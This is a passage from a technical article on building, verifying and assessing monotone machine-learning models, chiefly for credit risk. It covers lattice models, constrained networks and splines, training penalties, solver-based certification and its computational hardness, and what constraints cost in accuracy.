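Between the corners, the model takes a weighted average of the corner values, giving nearer corners more weight. At the centre of the square, all four corners have equal weight, so the prediction is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.4.

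To make the lattice increasing in late payments, it is enough to check the two pairs of corners that differ only in late payments: 0.1 ≤ 0.4 and 0.3 ≤ 0.8. At a debt level of b, moving from the fewest late payments to the most changes the prediction by

(1 − b) × (0.4 − 0.1) + b × (0.8 − 0.3)

This is a weighted average of the changes along two sides of the square, so if neither change is negative, the average isn't either. Two more inequalities, 0.1 ≤ 0.3 and 0.4 ≤ 0.8, guarantee the same for debt. Training therefore only has to make the corner values satisfy four inequalities for the model to be monotone at every point in the square.

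Debt and late payments also interact here, since going from the fewest late payments to the most adds 0.3 at the lowest debt and 0.5 at the highest.

With the other input fixed, the output of this kind of lattice changes in a straight line. Modellers therefore usually pass each input through its own calibrator first, a one-dimensional curve made of straight segments that keep the right direction. Calibrators let an effect level off. Size is a harder problem, because a lattice with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, which means 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. Each constrained input adds 2ᵈ⁻¹ inequalities. A practical model therefore has to combine many small lattices, each using a few inputs. Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, arrange lattices and calibrators in layers. Companies have used lattice methods in working ranking systems.

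### Limited slopes and ordered splines

Instead of restricting the signs of its weights, a modeller can limit how fast a network's output may change. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz. Suppose a network g can change by at most k when an input x rises by one unit. Now add a linear term:

f(x) = g(x) + kx

When x rises by one unit, g falls by at most k and the added term rises by exactly k, so f never falls. With several constrained inputs, each gets its own linear term. Kitouni and colleagues (2023) built monotone networks this way. The weights can have either sign, as long as they are small enough to keep g within the limit.

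The limit also caps how steeply f can rise. The slope of g lies between −k and k, so the slope of f lies between 0 and 2k. With k = 0.15, the model can only just reproduce the risks of 0, 0.30 and 0.40 from the earlier example, because g can rise by 0.15 and then fall by 0.05. A steeper first step would need a larger k. The modeller therefore needs a rough idea of the largest plausible effect before training.

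Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use curves that cannot fall. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has an adjustable curve on each connection between units, where an ordinary network has a single weight. The curves are splines, smooth joins of polynomial pieces, and a list of coefficients determines the shape of each one. If every coefficient is larger than the one before it, the spline rises throughout. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and the model calculates the coefficients from them:

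c₁ = w₁, and cₖ = cₖ₋₁ + exp(wₖ) for each later coefficient

Since the exponential is always positive, each coefficient exceeds the previous one whatever values training produces. For instance, w-values of 0.1, −1 and −2 give coefficients of 0.10, 0.47 and 0.60. The network also uses exponentials to keep its other weights positive. Krasnov and his co-authors replaced SiLU, the usual activation in such networks, with ReLU because SiLU falls slightly before it rises.

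An earlier monotone version, MonoKAN (2025), is monotone only for some parameter values, so its training must keep moving the parameters back into the permitted range. The new version doesn't need this correction. In tests by Krasnov and colleagues, its accuracy was close to that of the best other monotone networks. It scored 69.6% against their 69.5% on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in the United States, and 89.6% against their 91.3% on heart disease.

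This design is attractive because people can plot every curve. In a one-layer network, such a plot shows what an input contributes. In a deeper network, the later curves act on mixtures of inputs, so a reader learns little about a particular borrower from knowing that each of them rises.

### A language model with monotone parts

Text has no obvious columns to constrain, so Cooper, Nadali and their co-authors suggest ordering it by meaning. For instance, a prompt that asks for an explanation "without actionable steps" is stricter than one that only asks for an explanation, and the model's internal state should reflect this. They altered T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, very few by current standards.

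Models of this type alternate between attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which transform the result for each word separately. The researchers fix directions in the model's internal state that run from weaker to stronger meanings. Each altered feed-forward layer measures the state along these directions, passes the measurements through a small network with non-negative weights, and adds the result back to the state. If one state is stronger than another along all these directions, it is therefore still at least as strong after the layer.

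Cooper and colleagues left attention unconstrained because words such as "not" must be able to reverse a meaning. A chain of steps preserves an order only if every step does, so the model as a whole is not monotone, and they do not claim that it is. Adding a safety instruction to a prompt could still make the answer less cautious. The altered model was much harder to disrupt with adversarial inputs, though its summaries were slightly worse.

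### Training penalties

Modellers who don't want to change a network's design can add a penalty for violations to its training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ × violations

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises violations of monotonicity. In the 1990s, Sill and Abu-Mostafa introduced an early version of this penalty, which compares pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and penalises the model when their outputs are in the wrong order.

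Penalties discourage violations but do not rule them out. If keeping a violation that measures 0.01 reduces the network's prediction error by 0.02, it lowers the total loss whenever λ is less than 2. A larger λ makes this less likely, but training can only penalise violations at the points it examines, and a network with many inputs has far more input combinations than any procedure can try. In Tan's experiments, networks trained with a penalty still produced violations, while the network that was monotone by design produced none.

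A constraint built into the design also survives changes to the model. A network constrained to have non-negative weights still has them after retraining, so it stays monotone. Some modellers estimate uncertainty by switching off random units and comparing the predictions. The network stays monotone then too, because the remaining weights are still non-negative. A penalty does not guarantee monotonicity, so after each retraining someone would have to prove the new network monotone or at least search it for violations.

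How the penalty measures violations also matters. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) compare predictions with a straight line in a method called *DIM* (domain-informed monotonicity). For each batch of training cases, they fit a line to the model's predictions as a function of the constrained input. They then sort the cases by prediction and compare each increase in the prediction with the corresponding change in the line. If the prediction rises by less than the line does, they square the shortfall and add it to the penalty.

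This method mainly pulls predictions towards a straight line, so it does not measure monotonicity as usually defined. If three borrowers with zero, one and two serious late payments have predictions of 0, 0.30 and 0.40, the predictions are in the right order. The method still penalises them, because the fitted line rises by 0.20 per late payment and the second increase is only 0.10. If the predictions are instead 0.40, 0.20 and 0, the published formula gives a penalty of zero, because the fitted line slopes downwards and matches them exactly. Salim and colleagues expect the line to slope upwards for an increasing input, but their published algorithm does not check this. The method also compares cases in a batch that may differ in every other input as well. Pulling predictions towards a line may reduce overfitting, which was a large part of the aim, but it is poor evidence that a model is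 monotone.

### When another column undoes the constraint

Even a perfect guarantee of monotonicity in one column does not cover a change that moves several columns. In an invented example, an additive model of default risk has one column for income and another for the ratio of the loan to income. The modeller has made the model decreasing in income but has not constrained the ratio.

| | Income 40,000, loan 20,000 | Income 50,000, loan 20,000 | Income 50,000, loan 25,000 |
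|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-income ratio | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Starting risk | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contribution of income | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Contribution of the ratio | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Predicted risk | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

An applicant who earns 40,000 and wants to borrow 20,000 has a predicted risk of 0.25. If the same person earned 50,000, the higher income alone would lower the predicted risk by 0.02. But the ratio of loan to income would also drop from 0.5 to 0.4, and this model assigns more risk to the lower ratio, so the prediction would rise to 0.28. A lender might end up with such a model if it had granted loans at high ratios only to people it knew to be reliable for reasons the data do not record.

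The constraint on income holds throughout. It requires the risk to fall when income rises and the ratio stays the same, as between the first and last columns. But the ratio stays at 0.5 only if the person borrows 25,000. The modeller meant to guarantee that a higher income never counts against an applicant, but the constraint guarantees this only when the loan grows in proportion to income.

For a smooth model with income I, loan L and ratio r = L/I, the full effect of income on the prediction is

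∂f/∂I − (L/I²) × ∂f/∂r

The constraint makes the first term zero or negative. If the model assigns less risk to higher ratios, ∂f/∂r is negative, so the second term adds to the risk and may outweigh the first.

On GitHub, the developers of InterpretML, a toolkit for interpretable models, reported that boosted models tend to get around a constraint in this way, by using correlated inputs. If the constraint prevents the model from fitting a pattern through the income column, the model can fit it through the ratio instead. The developers suggested imposing the constraint after training by isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. Contributions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. This keeps the pattern from shifting to other columns during training, but if the model has already fitted it through a column such as the ratio, correcting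 only the income curve doesn't remove it.

The modeller can solve the problem in this example by making the predicted risk rise with the ratio. A higher income then lowers the risk through both columns. Tan describes credit models that work this way. They summarise a borrower's history in averages, maximums and counts, which all rise with the underlying amounts, and then apply a constrained model to the summaries. Because each step preserves the direction, the final prediction also moves in only one direction as the amounts rise.

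This solution fails if a single change moves two columns in directions that have opposite effects on the predicted risk. A borrower who uses 2,000 of savings to pay off a debt has less debt, which should lower the risk, and lower savings, which should raise it. A model can respect both constraints and still predict a higher risk after the repayment. A lender that wants to promise that paying off debt never counts against a borrower has to update both columns and compare the predictions before and after.

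## How to check whether a trained model is monotone

An unconstrained model can violate monotonicity even if its training data never do. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give an example with five bank customers in which a longer contract always comes with an equal or larger loan. A decision tree classifies all five correctly. But for a customer with an income of 30,000, it predicts a high loan for a contract length of 9 and only a medium loan for a length of 10. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) points out that the same can happen with neural networks. The trained model therefore needs to be checked, and the available methods range from inspecting a few curves to proving monotonicity for every possible input.

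### Curves and random tests

The quickest check is to draw individual conditional expectation curves for some cases and look for one that moves the wrong way. This can miss a violation even when the curves are accurate. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the COMPAS reoffending data with a penalty for violations. For one person in the data, the curves for all four constrained inputs looked monotone, but lowering several of these inputs together raised the prediction.

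| Predicted risk | No juvenile offence | One juvenile offence |
|---|---|---|
| No adult conviction | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One adult conviction | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For a person with one of each offence, removing either one lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.4, as it should, but removing both raises it to 0.6. The two curves for this person never reach the top left cell, because each changes only one input.

Random tests cover more of the input space, but they easily miss narrow violations. Suppose the output falls across 0.1% of an input's range. If a test measures the slope at 1,000 independent random points, the probability that they all miss that region is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 points.

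Comparing the outputs of random pairs is weaker still, because when two points are on opposite sides of a dip, the higher input usually still has the higher output. Suppose the input ranges from 0 to 1 and the output starts at zero and rises with a slope of 1, except between 0.500 and 0.501, where it falls equally steeply. A pair can reveal the violation only if both points are in the dip or within 0.001 of it. About four random pairs in a million reveal it, so a test of 1,000 pairs would miss it 99.6% of the time.

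More inputs make the problem worse. A violation that occurs only when each of five inputs is in a particular tenth of its range covers 1 in 100,000 of the possible combinations of input values.

### Tests chosen by a solver

Sharma and Wehrheim use a directed search for violations rather than a random one. They train a decision tree to imitate the model and translate the tree into logical conditions. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then looks for two inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity. If the original model also violates it on those inputs, the test has found a violation. If not, they add the model's outputs to the tree's training data and continue the search.

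They compared this with two kinds of random testing on 90 models, made by applying nine learning methods to ten datasets.

| Models with violations found | Neural networks (10) | LightGBM with constraints (10) | All models (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 4 | 0 | 42 |
| Random pairs, spread evenly | 6 | 0 | 58 |
| Pairs chosen by the solver | 8 | 2 | 68 |

The two LightGBM models are the most worrying, because their constraints should have made violations impossible. The cause may have been a fault in the software or the way it turned scores into classes. Either way, setting the constraint option doesn't remove the need to test the trained model.

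The solver searches only the tree that approximates the model, so finding no violation proves little about the model itself. Random tests found violations in nine models where the guided search had found none. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate and the trees seem to have approximated them poorly.

### From sampled slopes to a proof

A finite number of slope measurements can prove that a model is monotone if there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope at a point is a positive number s and can change by at most L per unit of distance, it stays positive at every point closer than s/L. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) applies this to smooth networks. Its algorithm, LipVor, measures the slope at more and more points until the neighbourhoods around them cover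 all permitted inputs or it finds a slope that is too low.

For example, if the slope is 0.2 at every point tested and L is 4, each point covers a distance of 0.05 in every direction. Ten or eleven points are enough to cover a single input that runs from 0 to 1. Two such inputs need at least 128 points, and five need more than 600,000. The researchers' upper limit on the number of steps also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

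LipVor can't certify a model that is flat anywhere, because a slope of zero at a point doesn't let it certify any of the area around that point. The user has to choose a minimum slope, and the algorithm rejects any model whose slope falls below it, even if the model is monotone. This is a drawback in credit scoring, where further late payments may eventually stop changing the score.

### An exact check

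Networks with ReLU activations allow an exact check because they consist of linear pieces. Within each piece, the same units are switched on and the slope is constant. The check finds the lowest slope among the pieces that can occur.

Take a network with two inputs, late payments p and debt b, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Only late payments are constrained. The network has three units:

h₁ = ReLU(p)

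h₂ = ReLU(p + b − 1.9)

h₃ = ReLU(p − b)

risk = 0.1 + 0.3h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.4h₃

Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ equal 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. When p rises, each active unit's total rises at the same rate, so the slope of the risk is

0.3z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.4z₃

The lowest value on paper is −0.5, with only the second unit on. But the second unit needs p + b to exceed 1.9, which requires p to be above 0.9, and the first unit is then on too. To exclude such impossible combinations, the check ties each z to the inputs. For the second unit, the conditions are

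p + b − 1.9 ≤ 0.1z₂

p + b − 1.9 ≥ −1.9(1 − z₂)

The highest and lowest values that p + b − 1.9 can take are 0.1 and −1.9. If z₂ is 1, the second condition requires p + b to be at least 1.9, and the first has no effect. If z₂ is 0, the first condition requires p + b to be at most 1.9, and the second has no effect. A problem that minimises a linear expression under conditions like these, with some variables limited to whole numbers, is called a mixed-integer linear program, and standard solvers exist for it.

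A solver does not have to try all eight combinations. If the second unit is off, no negative term remains, so the solver can discard those four combinations at once. The first unit must be on whenever the second is, which leaves two combinations.

| Units on | Slope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.2 | p = 1, b = 0.95 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.2 | p = 0.95, b = 1 |

The lowest slope is −0.2, so the network is not monotone. If p = 1 stands for ten late payments, a borrower with the highest debt has a predicted risk of 0.37 after nine late payments and 0.35 after ten. The violation covers only 0.25% of the possible inputs, and a test of 1,000 random points would miss it about 8% of the time. Curves for borrowers with debt below 0.95 would not show it.

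Changing −0.5 to −0.3 raises the lowest slope to 0, and the network passes. It still has a negative weight on a path from late payments to risk, so a design that allows only non-negative weights would have excluded it. Such a design would also have excluded one network that Liu and colleagues certified, in which 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output had a negative overall sign.

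A logic solver can instead search for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. Given two copies of the network, it looks for inputs p ≤ p∗ with the same debt, where the risk is higher at p than at p∗. For the original network, it could return p = 0.9 and p∗ = 1 with b = 1. This method also works for decision trees, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere.

### Training until the network passes

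An exact check can guarantee that a model is monotone, which training penalties alone cannot do. Liu and colleagues train a network with a penalty on wrong-way slopes at 1,024 random points, redrawn at each step. They then calculate the lowest slope over all permitted inputs. If it is negative, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. They also had to penalise slopes that were only just positive, because otherwise the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero.

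The check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer for a two-layer network with 100 units in its first layer. Exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 on-off variables. The solver can sometimes stop early, because it only has to prove that the lowest slope is at least zero.

For deeper networks, the researchers divide the layers into blocks of two and check each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. A monotone network can still fail this check, because two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing network. The researchers therefore apply the penalty to each block during training.

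The certified networks were slightly more accurate than the alternatives available in 2020. On COMPAS they scored 68.8%, compared with 68.5% for XGBoost with constraints, 67.9% for deep lattice networks and 67.3% for networks with non-negative weights. On a large set of loan data, they beat deep lattice networks and networks with non-negative weights by only 0.1 percentage points. In tests by Krasnov and colleagues, the best newer monotone designs scored slightly higher on COMPAS without a solver, so accuracy is no longer a strong reason to prefer certified training.

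### Correcting predictions one at a time

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the network non-monotone and correct its predictions. To score a borrower, a solver finds the highest predicted risk among all versions of the same record with the same number of late payments or fewer. The system reports that value instead of the network's own output. In the three-unit example, a borrower with p = 1 and b = 1 would receive 0.37, the risk at p = 0.9, instead of the network's 0.35.

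The corrected output, which the researchers call the upper envelope, is always monotone. Adding a late payment only enlarges the set of records the solver searches, which can't lower the maximum. With several constrained inputs, the solver has to vary them together, because varying each one separately and taking the highest value can leave violations.

A lower envelope instead takes the lowest prediction among records with at least as many late payments. It would give 0.35 to both the borrower with nine late payments and the one with ten. Both envelopes are monotone, but the upper one raises some borrowers' predicted risk and the lower one reduces it. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever fits the training data better. A lender would also have to consider whom the correction would harm.

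The corrections were needed often for some inputs and rarely for others. In ordinary networks trained to predict heart disease, the researchers found a violation starting from 98.9% of test cases when they required predictions to be monotone in both blood pressure and cholesterol. For capital gains in a model of income, the figure was only 1.4%. Correcting the predictions left accuracy about the same.

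The researchers also used violations to improve training. For each training case, they found the worst violations, gave the inputs involved the same target value (or, for yes-or-no outcomes, the training case's label) and retrained the network. This reduced the number of test cases with violations by 62% on average. In the income model, it eliminated all 84 such cases for working hours but left 700 of 1,903 for capital gains, so the envelope was still needed to guarantee monotonicity.

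Each corrected prediction took a few seconds at most, on networks with 12 to 16 units per layer. Finding the worst violating pair anywhere in the input space took 48 minutes for a single constrained input. Computing the envelope is faster because one of the two records is already known. However, the solver must run for every prediction, and the time grows with network size.

### How hard the problem is

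These limits come from the problem itself as well as from the solvers available in 2020. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, September 2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in one input, given linear limits on the permitted inputs, is co-NP-complete. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established this result, as Wurm acknowledges, and his version gives an explicit construction. A violating pair can be verified by running the network twice, but every known method of proving that no such pair exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

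The construction turns a logical puzzle into a monotonicity check. Take a formula with many yes-or-no variables, and ask whether any assignment of values makes it true. Wurm builds a ReLU network g(z) whose output lies between 0 and 1. If no assignment works, the output is 0 everywhere, and if one does, the output reaches 1 somewhere. He then adds an input t, which runs from 0 to 1, and defines

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

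If g is always 0, M is also always 0 and so is monotone. If g(z) is positive for some z, raising t from 0 to g(z) lowers M from g(z) to 0. M is therefore non-decreasing in t exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method of checking monotonicity in every ReLU network would also quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no fast method for that exists.

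Wurm concludes that checking whether an arbitrary network is monotone is exactly as hard, in the worst case, as certifying robustness. Certifying robustness means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's decision, and much of the work on verifying networks has focused on it. The two checks may still take different amounts of time on a given network. Robustness checks usually examine a small neighbourhood of one input, while monotonicity has to hold across the whole input range.

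Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is ∀ℝ-hard for networks with the usual S-shaped activations. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, which researchers believe is harder than the problems in co-NP. This helps explain why LipVor, which accepts such activations, has to require a minimum slope. Liu and colleagues can also handle smooth activations by enclosing them between piecewise linear functions, but this loosens the bounds, so their method may reject a monotone network.

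Current verifiers rely heavily on bound propagation, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes. They start with a range for each input and calculate a range for each layer in turn. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends this method to slopes for a different purpose, but the same calculation could help to check monotonicity. If the lower bound on the slope is at least zero, the model is monotone in that region. If not, the verifier can divide the region and try again. In the three-unit example, the second unit is always off when debt is below 0.9, so the verifier can check 90% of the inputs in one step.

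Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) report in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that the bounds become looser as networks get deeper and input ranges get wider, and that exact verifiers still scale poorly with the number of units. The largest network that Liu and colleagues trained for their tests on tabular data had about 23,000 parameters. Current methods are far from able to produce this kind of proof for a large language model, which has billions of parameters.

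Fingerhut and colleagues avoid the problem by using monotonicity to simplify other checks. A network that is increasing in every input has its lowest output where all the inputs are lowest and its highest where all are highest, so two evaluations give its exact range. They build more general networks by subtracting one monotone network from another, and bound the output by evaluating both networks at the same two points. These bounds can show that a prediction stays within safe limits, but not that the combined network is monotone.

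### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the range of inputs that the solver examined. The original three-unit network fails the check over the full range but passes if debt is limited to at most 0.9, because the second unit never switches on in that range. A lender that relied on the limited check would have no guarantee for a borrower whose debt is 0.97.

The range of inputs checked can also be too wide. The number of accounts ever 90 days late cannot exceed the number ever 60 days late, but setting a separate range for each input allows records where it does. A network may fail the check only because of these impossible records. Wurm's version of the problem allows linear conditions between inputs, which can exclude such records.

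Data preparation can break monotonicity before the network receives its inputs. Suppose a program replaces any count of late payments above 20 with zero to correct presumed typing errors. The network may be monotone, but a borrower's 21st late payment will lower the predicted risk. The check has to include such steps, or someone has to show separately that each one preserves the direction.

Retraining invalidates the certificate, even if the weights barely change. The corrected three-unit network has a lowest slope of exactly zero. If retraining moves its negative weight from −0.3 to −0.31, the lowest slope becomes −0.01.

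Rounding can also break monotonicity, and it is easier to overlook. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to make a network smaller and faster. Suppose two active units each add 0.14 to the slope and a third subtracts 0.27, leaving a slope of 0.01. With the weights rounded to one decimal place, the slope becomes 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. Computers also round intermediate results inside the network, whereas the usual proofs assume exact arithmetic. Wurm treats finite precision as a separate source of difficulty. Rounding the final score is harmless because it can create ties but can't reverse the order of two scores.

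Modellers can protect against small rounding errors by requiring the lowest slope to exceed zero by a margin, although this rules out effects that level off completely. They should still run the check on the rounded weights that the lender will use.

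## What the constraint costs and when the expected direction is wrong

A constraint narrows the set of models that training can choose from, so the best constrained model cannot fit the training data better than the best unconstrained one. On new borrowers, the comparison can go either way. Koklev measured the difference on five public datasets with the three main boosting libraries. For each dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same training cases and the same search over settings. The "price of monotonicity" is the loss as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score:

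price = (score without constraints − score with constraints) / score without constraints × 100%

The two most important scores here are AUC and the Brier score. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. A borrower with a predicted risk of 0.2 adds 0.64 to the total if they default and 0.04 if they repay. Lower Brier scores are better, so the subtraction is reversed for this score, and a positive difference always means the constraint made the score worse.

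### The measured cost

The first two columns of losses below are averages over the three libraries. The last column comes from a separate XGBoost experiment in which Koklev deliberately reversed every constraint.

| Dataset | Cases | Constrained inputs | AUC loss | Brier loss | AUC loss, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans between individuals) | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
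| Give Me Some Credit (consumer credit) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The largest AUC loss for any individual library was 2.9%, for LightGBM on the Polish data. CatBoost did slightly better with constraints on the German data, but that test set had only 300 borrowers. To estimate how much the results depend on the test cases, Koklev used a paired bootstrap, redrawing each test set 1,000 times with replacement and scoring both models on the same redrawn cases. In 10 of the 15 comparisons, the range covering the middle 95% of the AUC losses excluded zero.

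A relative loss in AUC looks smaller than it is, because random guessing already scores 0.5. If a model's AUC drops by 2.4%, from 0.80 to 0.781, the model loses about 6% of its advantage over guessing.

The Polish result is much worse on the Brier score than on AUC. Koklev treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, but the score also worsens when a model separates risky companies from safe ones less sharply. This weaker separation probably explains much of the 12.9% worsening in the Brier score. Koklev also measured the average share of true bankruptcies among the companies a model ranks as riskiest, which fell 14% to 16%. Fewer than 5% of the companies went bankrupt, so AUC mostly reflects comparisons with companies that were never close to failing.

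Koklev suggests that the model lost much performance on the Polish data because there were many constraints for a moderate number of cases. Five datasets can't establish this. The German data had the fewest cases but only a small loss, and Give Me Some Credit had almost no loss even though its share of constrained inputs was nearly as large as in the Polish data. Some of the Polish constraints may be false. One requires predicted risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity. A company with long-term liabilities of 5 million and equity of −1 million has a ratio of −5, so the constraint treats it as safer, all else equal, than a healthy company with a ratio of 0.5. Part of the loss may also come from the midpoint rule rather than from monotonicity.

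These losses in performance are probably smaller than a careless modeller would see. Koklev left an input unconstrained if its direction was doubtful and checked the chosen directions against the training data, and constraints that already agree with the data change little. Koklev is also a single independent author working with public datasets, and split each dataset into training and test data only once, so the bootstrap does not show how much a different split would change the results. Still, the two largest datasets give fairly good evidence that a few well-chosen constraints reduce performance very little when data are plentiful. Lenders also have legal reasons to accept a small reduction.

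### Why a true constraint can improve predictions

Suppose 20% of borrowers with two late payments default, and 24% of those with three do. In a dataset with 50 borrowers in each group, the observed rates will be in the wrong order by chance more than a quarter of the time. With 5,000 in each group, this happens in fewer than one in a million such datasets.

Suppose the true rates are 20% for two late payments and 24% for three, but a small dataset shows 26% and 18%. An unconstrained model may reproduce the rates in the dataset, making each prediction wrong by 6 percentage points. The best a constrained model can do on these groups is predict 22% for both, which makes each prediction wrong by 2.

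This improvement isn't a lucky choice of numbers. Let s and t be the true rates for two and three late payments, and let d be half the gap between the observed rates when they are in the wrong order. For groups of equal size, averaging the observed rates reduces the total squared error by

2d² + 2d(t − s)

If the expected direction is true, t is at least as large as s, so averaging always helps. If the true order is the reverse, averaging still helps when the true gap is smaller than d. That can happen in a small sample, where noise exaggerates the observed gap. In a large sample the observed gap is close to the true one, so d is about half the true gap and averaging makes the predictions worse.

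More data therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of a true constraint, which fits the tiny losses on Lending Club and Give Me Some Credit. It does not reduce the harm of a false constraint.

Economic forecasters have more to gain, because their time series are short and many of their indicators move together. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, a Bank of England staff paper, Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) review studies in which constraints improved forecasts of stock returns and oil prices. They also describe a constrained model of British inflation that forecast about as well as an unconstrained boosted model and a random forest. They helped build the constrained model, so their assessment of it is not independent.

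### How much a wrong direction can cost

When every direction was reversed, the average AUC loss for XGBoost rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the average Brier loss from 3.0% to 11.0%. Koklev takes this as support for the original directions. The result supports them as a group, but one badly chosen constraint could easily go unnoticed, because reversing the effect of late payments alone causes such large losses.

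At least two of the Taiwanese constraints are doubtful. One requires predicted risk to rise with the credit limit, on the grounds that a larger limit means more exposure. But banks tend to give high limits to customers they already trust, so default may well become less common as limits rise. Another requires risk to rise with the code for marital status, because single people default more often on average. But the groups being compared differ in other ways too, and marital status has no natural order.

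A wrong constraint does have a maximum cost. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, points out that a model which ignores an input satisfies a constraint in either direction. Training can always fall back on such a model. For the best models of each kind, this gives

0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of removing the constrained inputs

The bound holds for any measure of accuracy and for training penalties. A model with six reversed constraints on Give Me Some Credit could have ignored those inputs, so the 21.2% loss mainly shows how useful they were. Other inputs can also supply the information that a constraint removes, which may be why reversal did comparatively little harm on the Polish data, where 23 financial ratios were unconstrained.

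Kriuk shows this with records of 26,681 fires in Eurasia. The models predict one of three severity levels from temperature, humidity, wind and rainfall, and some also use the fire's latitude and longitude. Only the weather inputs are constrained. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each level equal weight, however rare it is.

| | With location | Without location |
|---|---|---|
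| No constraints | 0.832 | 0.736 |
| Weather constrained | 0.784 | 0.389 |
| Weather removed | 0.703 | 0.313 |
| Cost of the constraints | 0.047 | 0.347 |
| Most they could cost | 0.129 | 0.423 |

The same constraints reduce the model's performance seven times as much when it isn't given the fire's location. Location partly stands in for weather, so a model that has it can lose much of what the weather inputs contribute and still perform nearly as well. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that a constraint is true, because the model may just not need the input.

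Training does not always find the best model, so measured losses in accuracy can violate the bound. Kriuk made 318 comparisons in which one type of model should never have beaten another, but in 18 of them it did, by as much as 0.022. Kriuk therefore treats smaller differences, including some of his own, as too uncertain to interpret. The bound also applies only to cases like those used to measure accuracy, so a lender that moves into a new market with a wrong constraint could lose more accuracy than the bound allows.

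### Who gains and who loses

These figures are averages over many cases, but a constraint raises some individual predictions and lowers others. In the example with 50 borrowers per group, the predicted risk for people with two late payments falls from 26% to 22%, while the predicted risk for people with three rises from 18% to 22%. Both changes are corrections, because risk does in fact rise with the number of late payments.

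*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compares constrained and unconstrained XGBoost models on Lending Club data. The constraints moved predicted risks towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, and the researchers offer this as the reason the constrained model performed worse. Some of that difference is to be expected, because defaulters tend to start with higher predictions, which drop more when predictions move towards the average.

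The researchers conclude that constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit, but the effect depends on where the lender sets its cut-off. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20% and constraints move every prediction a tenth of the way towards it. A lender that refuses anyone above 15% would now refuse an applicant whose predicted risk rises from 14.5% to 15.05%. A lender with a cut-off of 30% would now accept an applicant whose predicted risk falls from 30.5% to 29.45%. Strict lenders would approve fewer people and lenient ones more, unless they adjusted their cut-offs.

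Comparing defaulters with other borrowers also doesn't show whether the losses fall mainly on particular groups, such as younger applicants or people with short credit histories. A lender would have to compare the two models' decisions for each group, because a constraint that does almost no harm on average can still matter a great deal to a small group.

### Three reasons the data may disagree

When an unconstrained model contradicts an expected direction, the right response depends on the cause. Noise is the easiest cause to deal with. Wang and Gupta's model of Taiwanese credit card users, for example, underestimated the risk of the people furthest behind on their payments. More data would probably have corrected the error, and a constraint corrects it without collecting more.

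The second cause is that people acted on the risk before anyone recorded the outcome. The best-known example comes from research on pneumonia in the 1990s, in which a program learned from hospital records the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients (Caruana et al., 2015). The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthma patients.

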